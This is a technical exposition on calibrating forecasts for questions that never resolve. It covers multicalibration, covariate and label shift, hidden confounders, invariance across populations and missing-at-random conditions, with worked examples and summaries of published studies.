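Exact calibration over H also protects against a shift when w is a weighted sum of functions in H, because a weighted sum of zero averages is zero. In the two-type example, w is 0.4 times the function for A plus 1.6 times the function for B, so exact calibration within both types protects against any change in their proportions. If each average is only within α of zero, the errors can add up, and the average forecast on this Q could be off by as much as (0.4 + 1.6)α = 2α.

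A forecaster can get the average outcome on Q right without being calibrated at each forecast. Suppose B questions are split evenly between long and short horizons, and half come true at either horizon. The forecaster gives 0.9 to A questions, 0.3 to long-horizon B questions and 0.7 to short-horizon ones. On Q, which is 20% A and 80% B, the average forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, exactly the share that comes true. But the questions given 0.3 and those given 0.7 both come true half the time.

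An audit by type alone would pass this forecaster, because its errors on B cancel. To catch them, H must include functions that depend on the forecast. The function that picks out B questions given 0.3 has an average of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 on P, well above the tolerance of 0.01. The weaker condition, in which the weighting functions depend only on the features, is called multiaccuracy. It is enough for estimating how many of a thousand unresolvable questions have the answer yes, but not for relying on the forecasts of 70%.

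### One forecaster for many populations

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with propensity scoring, the standard way to carry survey results from one population to another. Propensity scoring reweights the outcomes from the source by an estimated density ratio, so it needs a new estimate for every target. A multiaccurate forecaster is trained once on the source, and anyone can then average its forecasts over the people in a new target.

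They prove that the second method can be almost as good as the first. Let c be the density ratio that propensity scoring estimates. Its estimate of the target's average outcome is E_P[cY], and the forecaster's is E_Q[f] = E_P[wf]. These are close for two reasons:

- Replacing w with c changes E_P[wf] by at most E_P|w − c|, because f is never above 1.
- Replacing f with Y then changes E_P[cf] by at most α, if c is in H.

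So the forecaster's error is at most the error of propensity scoring plus α + E_P|w − c|. Kim and colleagues call this universal adaptability because it holds for every target at once.

They tested it on two US health surveys linked to death records, with NHANES (20,050 adults) as the source and NHIS (19,738 adults) as the target. The task was to estimate the share of people in NHIS who died within 15 years. The share was 27.7% in NHANES and 17.6% in NHIS, partly because the proportion of people aged 75 or over was about twice as high in NHANES. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points for everyone and for some of the study's 12 subgroups.

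| Group in the target | Source average | Propensity scoring | Random forest | Random forest trained on reweighted data | Random forest with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 5.18 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 or over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
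| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.66 | 1.30 | 0.52 |

The audited forest did better than propensity scoring overall and in 9 of the 12 subgroups, without using the target in training. It also beat the ordinary forest in 11 of the 12. But most of the overall improvement came from using the features, since the ordinary forest had already cut the error from 10.10 to 1.11. The audits helped most in groups where the ordinary forest was badly wrong, such as 18–24-year-olds. Only 2.2% of that group died in the target, so an error of 6.03 points is more than twice the actual death rate.

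Kim and colleagues tested averages, using the multiaccuracy condition, and didn't report whether 30% of the people given a 30% risk died. In *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, Ye and Li (2024) extended the method to studies where researchers lose track of some patients before the outcome is known, and also found it competitive with propensity scoring.

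### When the density ratio isn't in the collection

If no function in H equals w, we can use the nearest one. For any h in H,

|E_P[w(Y − f)]| ≤ |E_P[h(Y − f)]| + |E_P[(w − h)(η − f)]|.

The left-hand side is the error in the average forecast on Q. The first term on the right is at most α, and the second is at most the root mean square of w − h times the root mean square of η − f. The bound on this error therefore grows linearly with the distance between the true density ratio and the audited collection.

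Auditing the two-type forecaster only with h = 1 gives the same bound of 0.12 as before. Adding the two types and their weighted sums to H reduces the distance to zero.

*Multicalibration Boosting* proves a more general bound of this kind, with a constant in place of the unknown size of η − f. It also shows when calibration within groups carries over from P to Q. For example, to stay calibrated within each topic on Q, a forecaster must pass audits on P weighted by the product of each topic's indicator and each candidate density ratio. The tolerance on Q is then α plus a constant times the distance from w to the nearest candidate.

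Two experiments show how much the choice of H matters. Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online interviews to estimate how many people voted in the 2014 US midterm election, and made the differences between source and target artificially extreme. When a decision tree generated the shift, audits with trees kept the error low. When a logistic model generated it, tree audits left considerable error, while audits with ridge regression, a linear method, did well. In the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting*, nonlinear combinations of features defined the targets, and trees did much better than linear audits. The paper recommends building H around the shifts one expects, and using a flexible method such as trees if one has little idea what to expect.

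We can check whether H is adequate for a particular target without answers from Q. We can estimate w from the features of both populations, as before, and see how close it is to the functions in H. We could also add the estimate to H and audit again.

### Rare groups

A violation counts for less if few questions contribute to it. Suppose the target consists only of questions from a group that makes up 2% of P. The density ratio is then 1/0.02 = 50 in the group and 0 elsewhere. If the audit guarantees that |E_P[h(Y − f)]| is at most 0.01 for this group, the average error within it is at most

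0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5.

This guarantee is worthless. Someone who gave 50% to every question in the group could promise the same without any data.

The 98/2 example shows that this can happen. If the forecaster predicts 0.9 for everything, the audit gives 0 for A and 0.02 × (−0.4) = −0.008 for B. Both are within the tolerance of 0.01, so the procedure stops at once and leaves the forecast for B 40 percentage points too high.

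One remedy is to divide each violation by the size of the group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the worst calibration error within any group alongside the undivided measure, which can be low even when a small group has a large error. *Multicalibration Boosting* makes a smaller correction, dividing the violation by the root mean square of h. For type B this gives 0.008/√0.02 = 0.057, which the audit would catch. But even if every group passes at 0.01 on this measure, the error within a 2% group could still be 0.01/√0.02, or about 7 percentage points.

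The underlying problem is a lack of data. Among 1,000 resolved questions, we would expect 20 from the group. If half of those resolve yes, the standard error of that proportion is 11 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 2,500 questions from the group, and so 125,000 resolved questions in all. The shortage matters for unresolvable questions because the resolved questions most like them may well be the rare ones settled by a leak or an inquiry.

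### How many resolved questions are needed?

The required sample size depends on the tolerance, the rarity of the groups and, to a lesser extent, their number. The original method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sets its tolerance within each group, and its sample bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from ten groups to a million multiplies the bound by only six, while making the rarest group a quarter as common multiplies it by eight. Computing time is a bigger obstacle to using very many groups. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of groups or some power of that number, unless the collection has a structure that makes the search easier.

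*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a learner needs about 1/ε³ resolved questions to reach error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Here ε is the largest expected calibration error after reweighting by any function in H, so errors in a rare group still count for less. Marginal calibration needs only about 1/ε² questions, because the learner can estimate the base rate and predict it every time. Halving ε therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for marginal calibration. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants as well, that is a million questions compared with 10,000.

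The extra factor comes from collections of groups that force a forecaster to get η nearly right almost everywhere. The proof constructs a population with about 1/ε feature values, in which η rises from one value to the next. A small collection of groups is enough to make any multicalibrated forecaster accurate across these values, and estimating η at each of them takes about 1/ε² questions. With a fixed number of groups, the rate goes back to 1/ε² because we can count outcomes in every combination of groups, although ten overlapping groups can have 1,024 combinations.

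Until recently, the methods that achieved the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised forecasters, which could give the same question two different probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026) achieve this rate with deterministic forecasters in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. The best earlier rate for deterministic forecasters was about 1/ε⁶.

All these results assume independent questions, so they understate the data needed when many questions concern the same event, as on Kalshi.

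### Calibration and accuracy

Multicalibration needn't make forecasts less accurate. When P is known exactly, every correction lowers the Brier score, as we saw. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of forecasters, there is a multicalibrated forecaster whose mean squared distance from η is less than 6α above that of the best in the set. At α = 0.01 this allows an increase of up to 0.06, which is more than the constant forecaster's entire mean squared distance of 0.04 in the two-type example. The bound is therefore reassuring only for small tolerances.

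With limited data, there is a trade-off between calibration within groups and overall accuracy. In the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting*, using more groups and narrower forecast ranges improved calibration but could slightly worsen overall accuracy, especially when few cases fell in each combination of group and forecast range. Ordinary boosting, which aims only at overall accuracy, reached a lower squared error. Running the multicalibration procedure for too long also made it fit noise. Stopping early helped, and choosing when to stop by cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-out data, worked well throughout.

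Wu and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated forecaster can be close to the most accurate possible on Q if H meets two conditions. First, multiplying any function in H by an allowed density ratio must give another function in H. Second, whenever η predicts better than a constant by a margin γ on a large enough set of questions, some function in H must do so too. If the forecaster's multicalibration error is also small enough, its Brier score on every allowed target is within 3γ of the best possible score. The gap between the two scores is the average of (f − η)² on Q, so the forecaster is nearly conditionally calibrated there.

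This doesn't contradict the impossibility results for conditional calibration, because the second condition is an assumption about the world, and it fails if the answers follow no pattern that H can detect. The theorem is also far from practical. It guarantees that a forecaster using ten different probabilities is within 0.03 of the best score only if its root mean square calibration error under each reweighting is at most 6 billionths.

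### Unaudited features and missing overlap

Multicalibration gives no protection against a shift in a feature that the audits ignore. In the example of the ministers' reports, a forecaster that gives 60% to every knowledge question passes an audit by topic perfectly, although only 40% of those questions come true in Q. An audit by department would have revealed the problem in P, where the forecast is 30 points too high for the quarter of those questions about another department's report.

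A cleverer audit can't make up for a missing feature. In one simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting*, neither the groups nor the features that defined them were available to the audit. Every method then left the errors within groups almost unchanged, including the flexible tree-based one. The same applies to anything that affects both the answer to a question and its chance of being resolved but that nobody recorded. (Wu and colleagues also consider weighting functions that depend on the outcome, which are relevant when the link itself changes.)

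Even the right features don't help without overlap. Questions of a type that never resolves add zero to E_P[h(Y − f)], so an audit can't detect errors in their forecasts, even if H includes that type.

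## What happens when the link between features and answers also changes?

If the link changes, even a conditionally calibrated forecaster can be wrong on Q. Write η_P(x) and η_Q(x) for the true conditional probabilities in the two populations. At any x that occurs in both,

η_Q(x) − f(x) = [η_Q(x) − η_P(x)] + [η_P(x) − f(x)].

The first bracket is the change in the link, and the second is the forecaster's error on P. Conditional calibration on P makes the second bracket zero and has no effect on the first. In the earlier example, ministers had read the report in 60% of the leaked cases but only 30% of the secret ones. A forecaster that gives 60% is exactly right on P and 30 points too high on Q. A forecaster that is worse on P could do better on Q. One that gives 40%, for instance, is off by 20 points on P but by only 10 on Q.

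For a forecaster that is marginally calibrated on P, the drift in a level set becomes

E_Q[Y | f=v] − v = E_Q[η_Q − η_P | f=v] + Cov_P(w, η_P | f=v) / E_P[w | f=v].

The covariance term is the drift caused by the change in the mix of features. Conditional calibration removes it, and so does multicalibration on features if w is in the audited collection. Neither removes the other term, which comes from the change in the link between features and answers.

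### Two worlds with the same evidence

No method can use resolved questions and the features of unresolved ones to work out how the link has changed. Two worlds could agree on every question in P, including its answer, and on the features of every question in Q. The answer to every knowledge question in Q could still be yes in the first world and no in the second. A forecasting method has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must give any such question the same forecast v in both. That forecast is off by 1 − v in the first world and by v in the second, so the error is at least 0.5 in one of them.

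We applied this argument from Afrin and Shihab earlier to a type of question that never resolves. But here overlap doesn't help, even if P contains a million questions with exactly the right features.

Assuming a limit on the size of the change also limits the forecaster's error. If η_Q is never more than 0.1 away from η_P, a forecaster that is conditionally calibrated on P is off by at most 0.1 on Q. The track record can't justify that limit, so it needs other support.

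Measuring how well an existing forecaster is doing is no easier. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even someone who knows everything about P and the distribution of features in Q can determine the accuracy of classifiers in general on Q only if the assumptions about the shift determine η_Q. They also propose a practical method that estimates accuracy from the share of target cases where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the source. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they point out that it must still fail on some kinds of shift.

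### When the base rate changes

Label shift is a change in the link that we can sometimes correct without target outcomes. The overall share of yes answers changes, but the distribution of features within the yes questions and within the no questions stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a disease and its symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes.

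Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 60% of patients with flu and 20% of the others have a cough. Among those with a cough, the share with flu is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 25%. If an epidemic raises the clinic's flu rate to 40%, that share becomes 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12) = 67%. A forecaster that still gives 25% is now 42 points too low.

The general correction multiplies the odds of η_P(x) by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Here the base-rate odds of flu rose sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3. The odds of flu given a cough were 1/3, so the new odds are 6 × 1/3 = 2.

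The clinic can also work out the new base rate without diagnosing anyone. If a share q of patients have flu, then 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) of them have a cough. If 36% are coughing, q must be 0.4. Lipton and colleagues use a classifier's predictions in place of the cough. The classifier can be inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as the table of its errors can be inverted. In this example, that means coughs are not equally common with and without flu.

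All this depends on knowing that the shift is label shift. A dust storm could also have raised the share of patients with coughs from 24% before the epidemic to 36%. If the link between coughs and flu stayed the same, 25% of coughing patients and about 5% of the others would have flu, or 12% overall instead of 40%. The clinic's old records and its new patients' coughs would be identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves, and conclude that any method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

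*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that such assumptions "cannot be verified without target labels". Target labels can refute some of them. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that label shift doesn't change how well a forecaster ranks yes questions above no questions, so a change in that ranking rules out label shift. Even an unchanged link between features and answers may not be enough for learning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a learner's data can be insufficient to tell two tasks apart, even though reweighting the source data greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

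### A feature that nobody recorded

A link can appear to change because X leaves something out. Take questions that all have the same recorded features x, and suppose that the answer also depends on a hidden condition U. For the knowledge questions, U might be that an aide had put the report in the minister's briefing pack. The answer is yes for 90% of questions where U holds and 40% where it doesn't, in both populations. But U holds for 80% of the resolved questions and only 30% of the unresolvable ones. Then

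η_P(x) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80,

η_Q(x) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The forecaster that gives 80% is conditionally calibrated on P but 25 points too high on Q, even though briefing packs affect ministers in the same way everywhere. The link changes by the difference in how often U holds multiplied by the difference U makes to the answer, (0.3 − 0.8) × (0.9 − 0.4) = −0.25. A hidden condition therefore does no harm if it is equally common in P and Q among questions with the same x, or if it is irrelevant to the answer, even when it is much rarer in Q.

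If someone records U, the shift is a covariate shift again. The two kinds of question have η of 0.9 and 0.4 in both populations. Among questions with these features, their density ratios are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A forecaster that gives 90% and 40% is right on both P and Q. Applying the earlier covariance formula to the 80% forecast gives the same drift of −0.25. A hidden feature therefore causes the same error as pooling different questions under one forecast, except that nobody can observe the density ratio.

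Recording U only for the resolved questions is less useful. If U has the same effect in Q, we can conclude that η_Q(x) lies between 0.4 and 0.9, but we need to know U for the questions in Q to determine where in that range it falls.

### How often does the link change in real data?

Outcomes from both populations make it possible to measure how much the link has changed. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) trains two classifiers to tell which population a case came from, one using the features and the other using both the features and the outcome. The measure is how much the outcome helps. In the example with U, with equally many questions from each population, learning that the answer is no raises the probability that a question came from Q from 50% to 0.45/0.65 = 69%. Oda proves that the measure is zero under pure covariate shift, however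 severe. On 202 pairs of datasets, it perfectly separated changes in the link from changes in the mix. But when the features alone nearly reveal which population a case came from, the measure must be small even if the link has changed, so Oda then treats a small value as inconclusive.

WhyShift is the largest study of how often this happens. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on tables of US census, taxi and traffic-accident data from one place or year and tested them on another. They estimated how much of the loss of accuracy came from the change in the mix of features and how much from the change in the link, by comparing the two links on a mix of features that was common in both populations. Here are the results for the seven shifts they examined most closely.

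| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to the link |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
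| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last shift was created artificially by resampling people by age within one state, because few natural shifts had been found in which the mix of people mattered most.

Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, the change in the link accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) These pairs were selected because the model did much worse on the target. On five older benchmarks, where the populations differ by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that group, so the link seems to have been fairly stable. The study measured accuracy, not calibration. It shows that a changed link is usually the main cause when a model of this kind does much worse in a new place, but not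 that links usually change.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the link changes because of missing features, such as local economic and political conditions that affect income but aren't in the census. They suggest recording a feature that makes the link stable, as with U. Better training methods seem to help less. In a 2024 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, they report that methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tries to supply some of the missing information by giving a language model a written description of each place.

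They expect the link to change less often in vision and language, because a photograph or a passage usually contains most of what determines its label. That is plausible for deciding whether a picture shows a cat. Forecasting questions are also text, but a question about what a minister had read contains very little of what determines its answer, so in this respect it is more like a row of census data.

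Evidence from social science points the same way. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses, following the same procedures as closely as possible. They used each site's result to predict the results at other sites, adjusting for features such as participants' age, gender, education and political ideology. If the link had been the same everywhere, 95% of their prediction intervals should have contained the other site's result. The actual share was lower, and sometimes lower than without the adjustment. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments where the recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. In healthcare, the mix and the link change together more often than not, according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026).

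More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues also found that the link usually changed less than the features. They measured the change in the link in standard deviations of what the features leave unexplained, and the change in the features as the typical difference in their averages, also in standard deviations. Someone who sees only the target's features could therefore use the shift in those features as a rough limit on the change in the link. Intervals built this way contained the right share of results and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

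They explain the pattern with a model in which the populations differ because of many small, random changes, and warn that it may fail if, say, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. It would fail in the example with U. If P and Q had the same mix of recorded features, the rule would predict no change in the link, but the actual change is 0.25/0.4, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Selecting questions by whether they resolve may be more like a change in recruitment than many small, random changes.

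### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab also used their language-model judges to test each shift assumption separately. They recalibrated the probabilities of 13 judges on one kind of task and applied the result to another, for 1,176 transfers in all. Their main method was Platt scaling, which adjusts two numbers to fit a curve of the same form as Le's for market prices.

They first tested each correction on artificial shifts made from the judges' real records, so that they knew what had changed. They simulated a changed link, for instance, by keeping the judge's scores and replacing the share of correct answers at each score with one minus that share. The table gives Brier scores on the target.

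| What changed | Recalibrated on source | Estimated correction | Correction using the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, strongly | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mix, mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Base rate only | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Link only | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The corrections reweight the source by features, except in the third row, where they adjust for the new base rate. Each works on the shift it was designed for, if that shift is large enough to matter. When the link between features and answers changes, reweighting does not help, even with the exact weights, because the mix of scores stays the same.

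Reweighting made no difference on the real tasks because their wording barely overlapped. Correcting for label shift made the average Brier score 0.023 worse than leaving the judges uncorrected, and did harm in 49% of transfers, so the tasks don't seem to differ only in their base rates. It is unclear whether the link between features and answers changed from task to task, because checking that requires overlap too.

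A few labelled cases from the target were more useful. For the eight judges in the main experiment, Platt scaling fitted on the source improved the average Brier score of 0.414 by 0.052 but made 34% of transfers worse. Fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the target, it improved the score by 0.136 and made 12% worse. The simpler temperature scaling improved it by 0.147 when fitted on the source and 0.171 when fitted on the target. Switching from Platt to temperature scaling on the source therefore helped about as much as fitting Platt scaling on the target instead.

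For four larger judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the source made predictions slightly worse on average, raising the Brier score by 0.018, while fitting it on the target lowered the score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's only frontier model at the time, showed the same pattern: the source fit raised its score by 0.052 and the target fit lowered it by 0.052. Each task had only 40 cases, so results for individual transfers are noisy.

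They also tested whether a large difference in the share of correct answers between two tasks could serve as a warning sign that recalibration will transfer badly. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring this difference also requires target answers, and even 16 of those are unavailable for unresolvable questions.

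### Learning from several populations

If we have outcomes from several populations, we can at least check whether the same forecast comes true more often in some than in others. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that rates patients at 90% likely to be ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between hospitals. Pooling equal numbers of these patients from each hospital would hide the difference, because 90% of them would be ill overall, exactly as forecast.

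The same check can reveal a hidden condition. Suppose U holds for 80% of the questions in one resolved population and 50% in another. Questions with the same recorded features then come true 80% of the time in the first and 65% in the second. This difference shows that something is missing from X, even if nobody has thought of briefing packs. The check would find nothing if U held for 80% of the questions in both populations.

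Wald and colleagues call a forecaster invariant if the share of events that come true at each forecast is the same in every training population. They prove that this is almost the same thing as calibration in every training population:

- A forecaster that is calibrated in every population is invariant, because the share that comes true at v is always v.
- An invariant forecaster becomes calibrated in all of them after a single recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the share that comes true there. This never increases its mean squared error in any of the populations.

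A model that is calibrated in each of several populations is also calibrated in any mixture of them, since its calibration error is zero in each and an average of zeros is zero. To extend this result beyond mixtures, Wald and colleagues assume a particular causal structure. In their medical example, smoking affects lung cancer, and cancer affects what an X-ray shows, in the same way at every hospital. Marks that technicians put on the X-rays are also related to cancer, but differently at each hospital.

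Their first theorem concerns features that follow bell curves given the outcome. Of these features, d are unstable, like the technicians' marks, meaning that their relation to the outcome changes between populations. The rest keep the same relation everywhere. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied populations, it must give zero weight to the unstable features, and is then calibrated in every other population of this kind. With 10 unstable features, this requires at least 21 populations. A second theorem gives a similar result for regression when the mix of causes also changes.

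These theorems apply only when there are no hidden variables and the population has no direct effect on the outcome. So they don't cover the example with U, where the omitted condition affects the answer and is more common in one population than in another.

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on real images. They compared training neural networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each training population against two ways of recalibrating a finished network. The figures are accuracies on places absent from the training data, for networks that were first trained in the ordinary way.

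| Method | Land use from satellite images, worst region | Tumours in tissue images, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 32.6% | 66.7% |
| Recalibrated on pooled data | 33.1% | 71.2% |
| Recalibrated for the worst training population | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Penalty for miscalibration in each population | 44.2% | 75.8% |

The gains are large, but the hospital results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the original network. Another experiment tested 300 networks on coloured digits whose colours became misleading in the test. Networks with better average calibration in the training populations tended to have higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.92 between calibration error and accuracy. But none of these figures measures calibration in the new population. Because the theory covers only linear models with unlimited data, Wald and colleagues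 regard it more as motivation than as a full justification.

### Weighting by the answer as well

Wu and colleagues extend the idea by letting the weighting functions of multicalibration depend on the answer, so that they can represent a changed link. Let h(x, y) = Q(x, y)/P(x, y), the density ratio for features and answers together. If the forecaster's errors on P still average zero in each level set after weighting by h, the forecaster is calibrated on Q, by the same proof as for features alone with h in place of w. In the example with U, and with the same mix of recorded features in both populations, h is 0.55/0.80 = 0.69 for a yes and 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 for a no. Applied to the forecast of 80%, the weighted average error on P is

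0.8 × 0.69 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 2.25 × 0.8 = −0.25,

so an audit with this h would find the whole error using only resolved questions. The difficulty is in knowing which h to use. We can estimate a density ratio for features from the questions in Q, but this one depends on their answers.

Their theorem allows for small errors. If the average squared violation is at most α for every target's density ratio, then no recalibration could improve the forecaster's Brier score on any of those targets by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 when α = 0.0001. They also prove that, when the weighting functions are the density ratios of several observed populations, this condition is equivalent to invariance up to the tolerance. This extends the result of Wald and colleagues from exact to approximate calibration, and to any set of targets with specified density ratios.

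In experiments on predicting numbers, the new training method did better than ordinary training, but training on target data did better still. The typical error in predicting income for new occupations was 0.428 with the new method, 0.487 with ordinary training and 0.332 with training on target data. For a ship's power consumption, the errors were 1.61, 1.92 and 1.18, in the same order. For estimating poverty from satellite images, the new method was barely ahead of ordinary training, with a correlation of 0.50 against 0.48, while training on target data gave 0.71.

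No useful forecaster can pass every audit of this kind. For features alone, η passes them all, but weighting functions that depend on the answer can make impossible demands. Take h(x, y) = y, which keeps the yes questions and discards the rest. For yes/no answers, Y² = Y, so the condition becomes

E_P[Y(Y − v) | f(X)=v] = (1 − v) E_P[Y | f(X)=v] = 0.

If the forecaster is also calibrated on P, the last average is v, so v(1 − v) = 0. The forecaster can then use only the forecasts 0 and 1, and must always be right. This is because, wherever the features leave the answer uncertain, a target can have the same features as P but contain only questions whose answer is yes, and no forecast below 100% is calibrated on that target.

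We therefore have to choose which changes of link to guard against, and Wu and colleagues show that guarding against more of them can mean giving up useful features. The constant forecaster, which uses no features, stays calibrated however the link changes, as long as the base rate stays the same. η_P uses every feature and stays calibrated under any change of mix, but a change in the link can make it wrong everywhere.

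## Do unresolvable questions keep the same link between features and answers?

The link between features and answers stays the same if, among questions with the same features, true claims are as likely to get an answer as false ones. That depends on why some questions get an answer and others don't.

### The independence condition

Pool P and Q, and let R = 1 for a resolvable question and R = 0 for an unresolvable one. Writing Pr for shares of the pool, η_P(x) is Pr(Y=1 | X=x, R=1) and η_Q(x) is Pr(Y=1 | X=x, R=0). Pure covariate shift requires these to be equal at every x that occurs in both populations, which means that R and Y are independent given X. Independence works in both directions, so the condition is equivalent to

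Pr(R=1 | X, Y=1) = Pr(R=1 | X, Y=0).

This second form is usually easier to judge. In the earlier case, ministers had read the report in 60% of the cases that leaked and 30% of those that stayed secret. Suppose there are 200 leaked cases and 800 secret ones. Then the truth leaked for 120 of the 360 true claims, or one in three, but for only 80 of the 640 false ones, or one in eight. The link would be unchanged only if those two rates were equal.

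Statisticians call a version of this condition "missing at random". Rubin used it in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) to work out when an analyst can ignore the process that makes data go missing. The name is a little misleading, because the chance of a gap may depend heavily on the features, as long as it doesn't depend on the missing value once we take the observed data into account. Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that Rubin's definition covers only the gaps that arose, so a dataset without gaps satisfies it automatically. Most later authors use a stronger definition that covers every pattern of gaps that could have arisen. If only answers can go missing, the stronger definition is the independence condition above.

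(Some statisticians would call it "missing completely at random" instead. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, use that name even when missingness depends on the features.)

Machine learning treats the same condition as a kind of sample selection bias. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) considers training data in which the chance of selection depends on the features but, once those are known, not on the answer. As we saw earlier, a method that models η directly then needs no correction, given overlap and enough data. In one experiment, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. The harm to logistic regression, which models η directly, shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which also relies on the mix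 of features, got worse with more data.

Zadrozny advises putting every variable that affects selection into X. If doctors decide who gets a treatment, X should include whatever they looked at. But recording more variables can also break the condition, as in the example with rumours. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, show that this can happen even if the extra variable has no missing values.

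Suppose half of ministers are diligent and, independently, half have a careful clerk. Diligent ministers read 80% of reports and the others read 40%. A question about what a minister read resolves only if the clerk was careful, so 60% of answers are yes whether or not the question resolves. Suppose X also includes the thickness of the minister's correspondence file, which is thick if the minister is diligent or the clerk is careful. Among thick files, 60% of answers to resolvable questions are still yes. The unresolvable questions come from careless clerks, so their ministers must be diligent, and 80% of their answers are yes.

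The file's thickness affects neither the reading nor the resolution. Mathur and colleagues prove that, apart from some special mechanisms, if any set of recorded variables makes the condition hold, then so does the set of fully recorded variables that causally influence the outcome or whether it goes missing. In their study of changes in sexual identity in Stockholm, this rule excluded income, and wrongly including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

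### Six reasons why a question has no answer

The table gives an example of each reason. X needs to include the circumstances that made a question unresolvable, and these must be recorded for resolved questions too. X can't include the fact that a question is unresolvable, because overlap would then fail.

| Reason | Example | Does X record the circumstances? | Could the reason depend on the answer? | Do comparable resolved questions exist? |
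|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Did this farm overstate its land in a subsidy claim? | Often | Yes, if inspectors follow suspicions | Yes, from audits |
| Lost records | Did anyone inspect the ferry in the week before it sank? | Sometimes | Yes, if someone destroyed the records | Yes, for other ferries |
| Distant date | Will people still live in Venice in 2300? | Yes | Not for a fixed date | Not at that horizon |
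| Counterfactual | Would fewer than 100 people in the county have died that winter if its schools had closed? | Partly | Yes, if officials acted on what they expected | Perhaps, from counties that closed schools |
| Private mental state | Had the minister already decided to resign when denying it on television? | Rarely | Yes | A few, from diaries and leaks |
| Vague wording | Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July? | The wording, but not later events | Yes, if the outcome is borderline | Yes, where the outcome was clear |

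The link between features and answers is most likely to hold when answers are missing because checking them all would take too much time or money. If the agency audits farms by lottery, R is independent of Y by design. If inspectors go where a neighbour has complained, audited farms will probably have more false claims than other farms with the same recorded features, unless X includes the complaints. Forecasting researchers also have to limit their checks. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, which comes to about 325 hours for all 1,499. An expert checked 100 questions chosen at random, so the answers could not influence which ones were checked.

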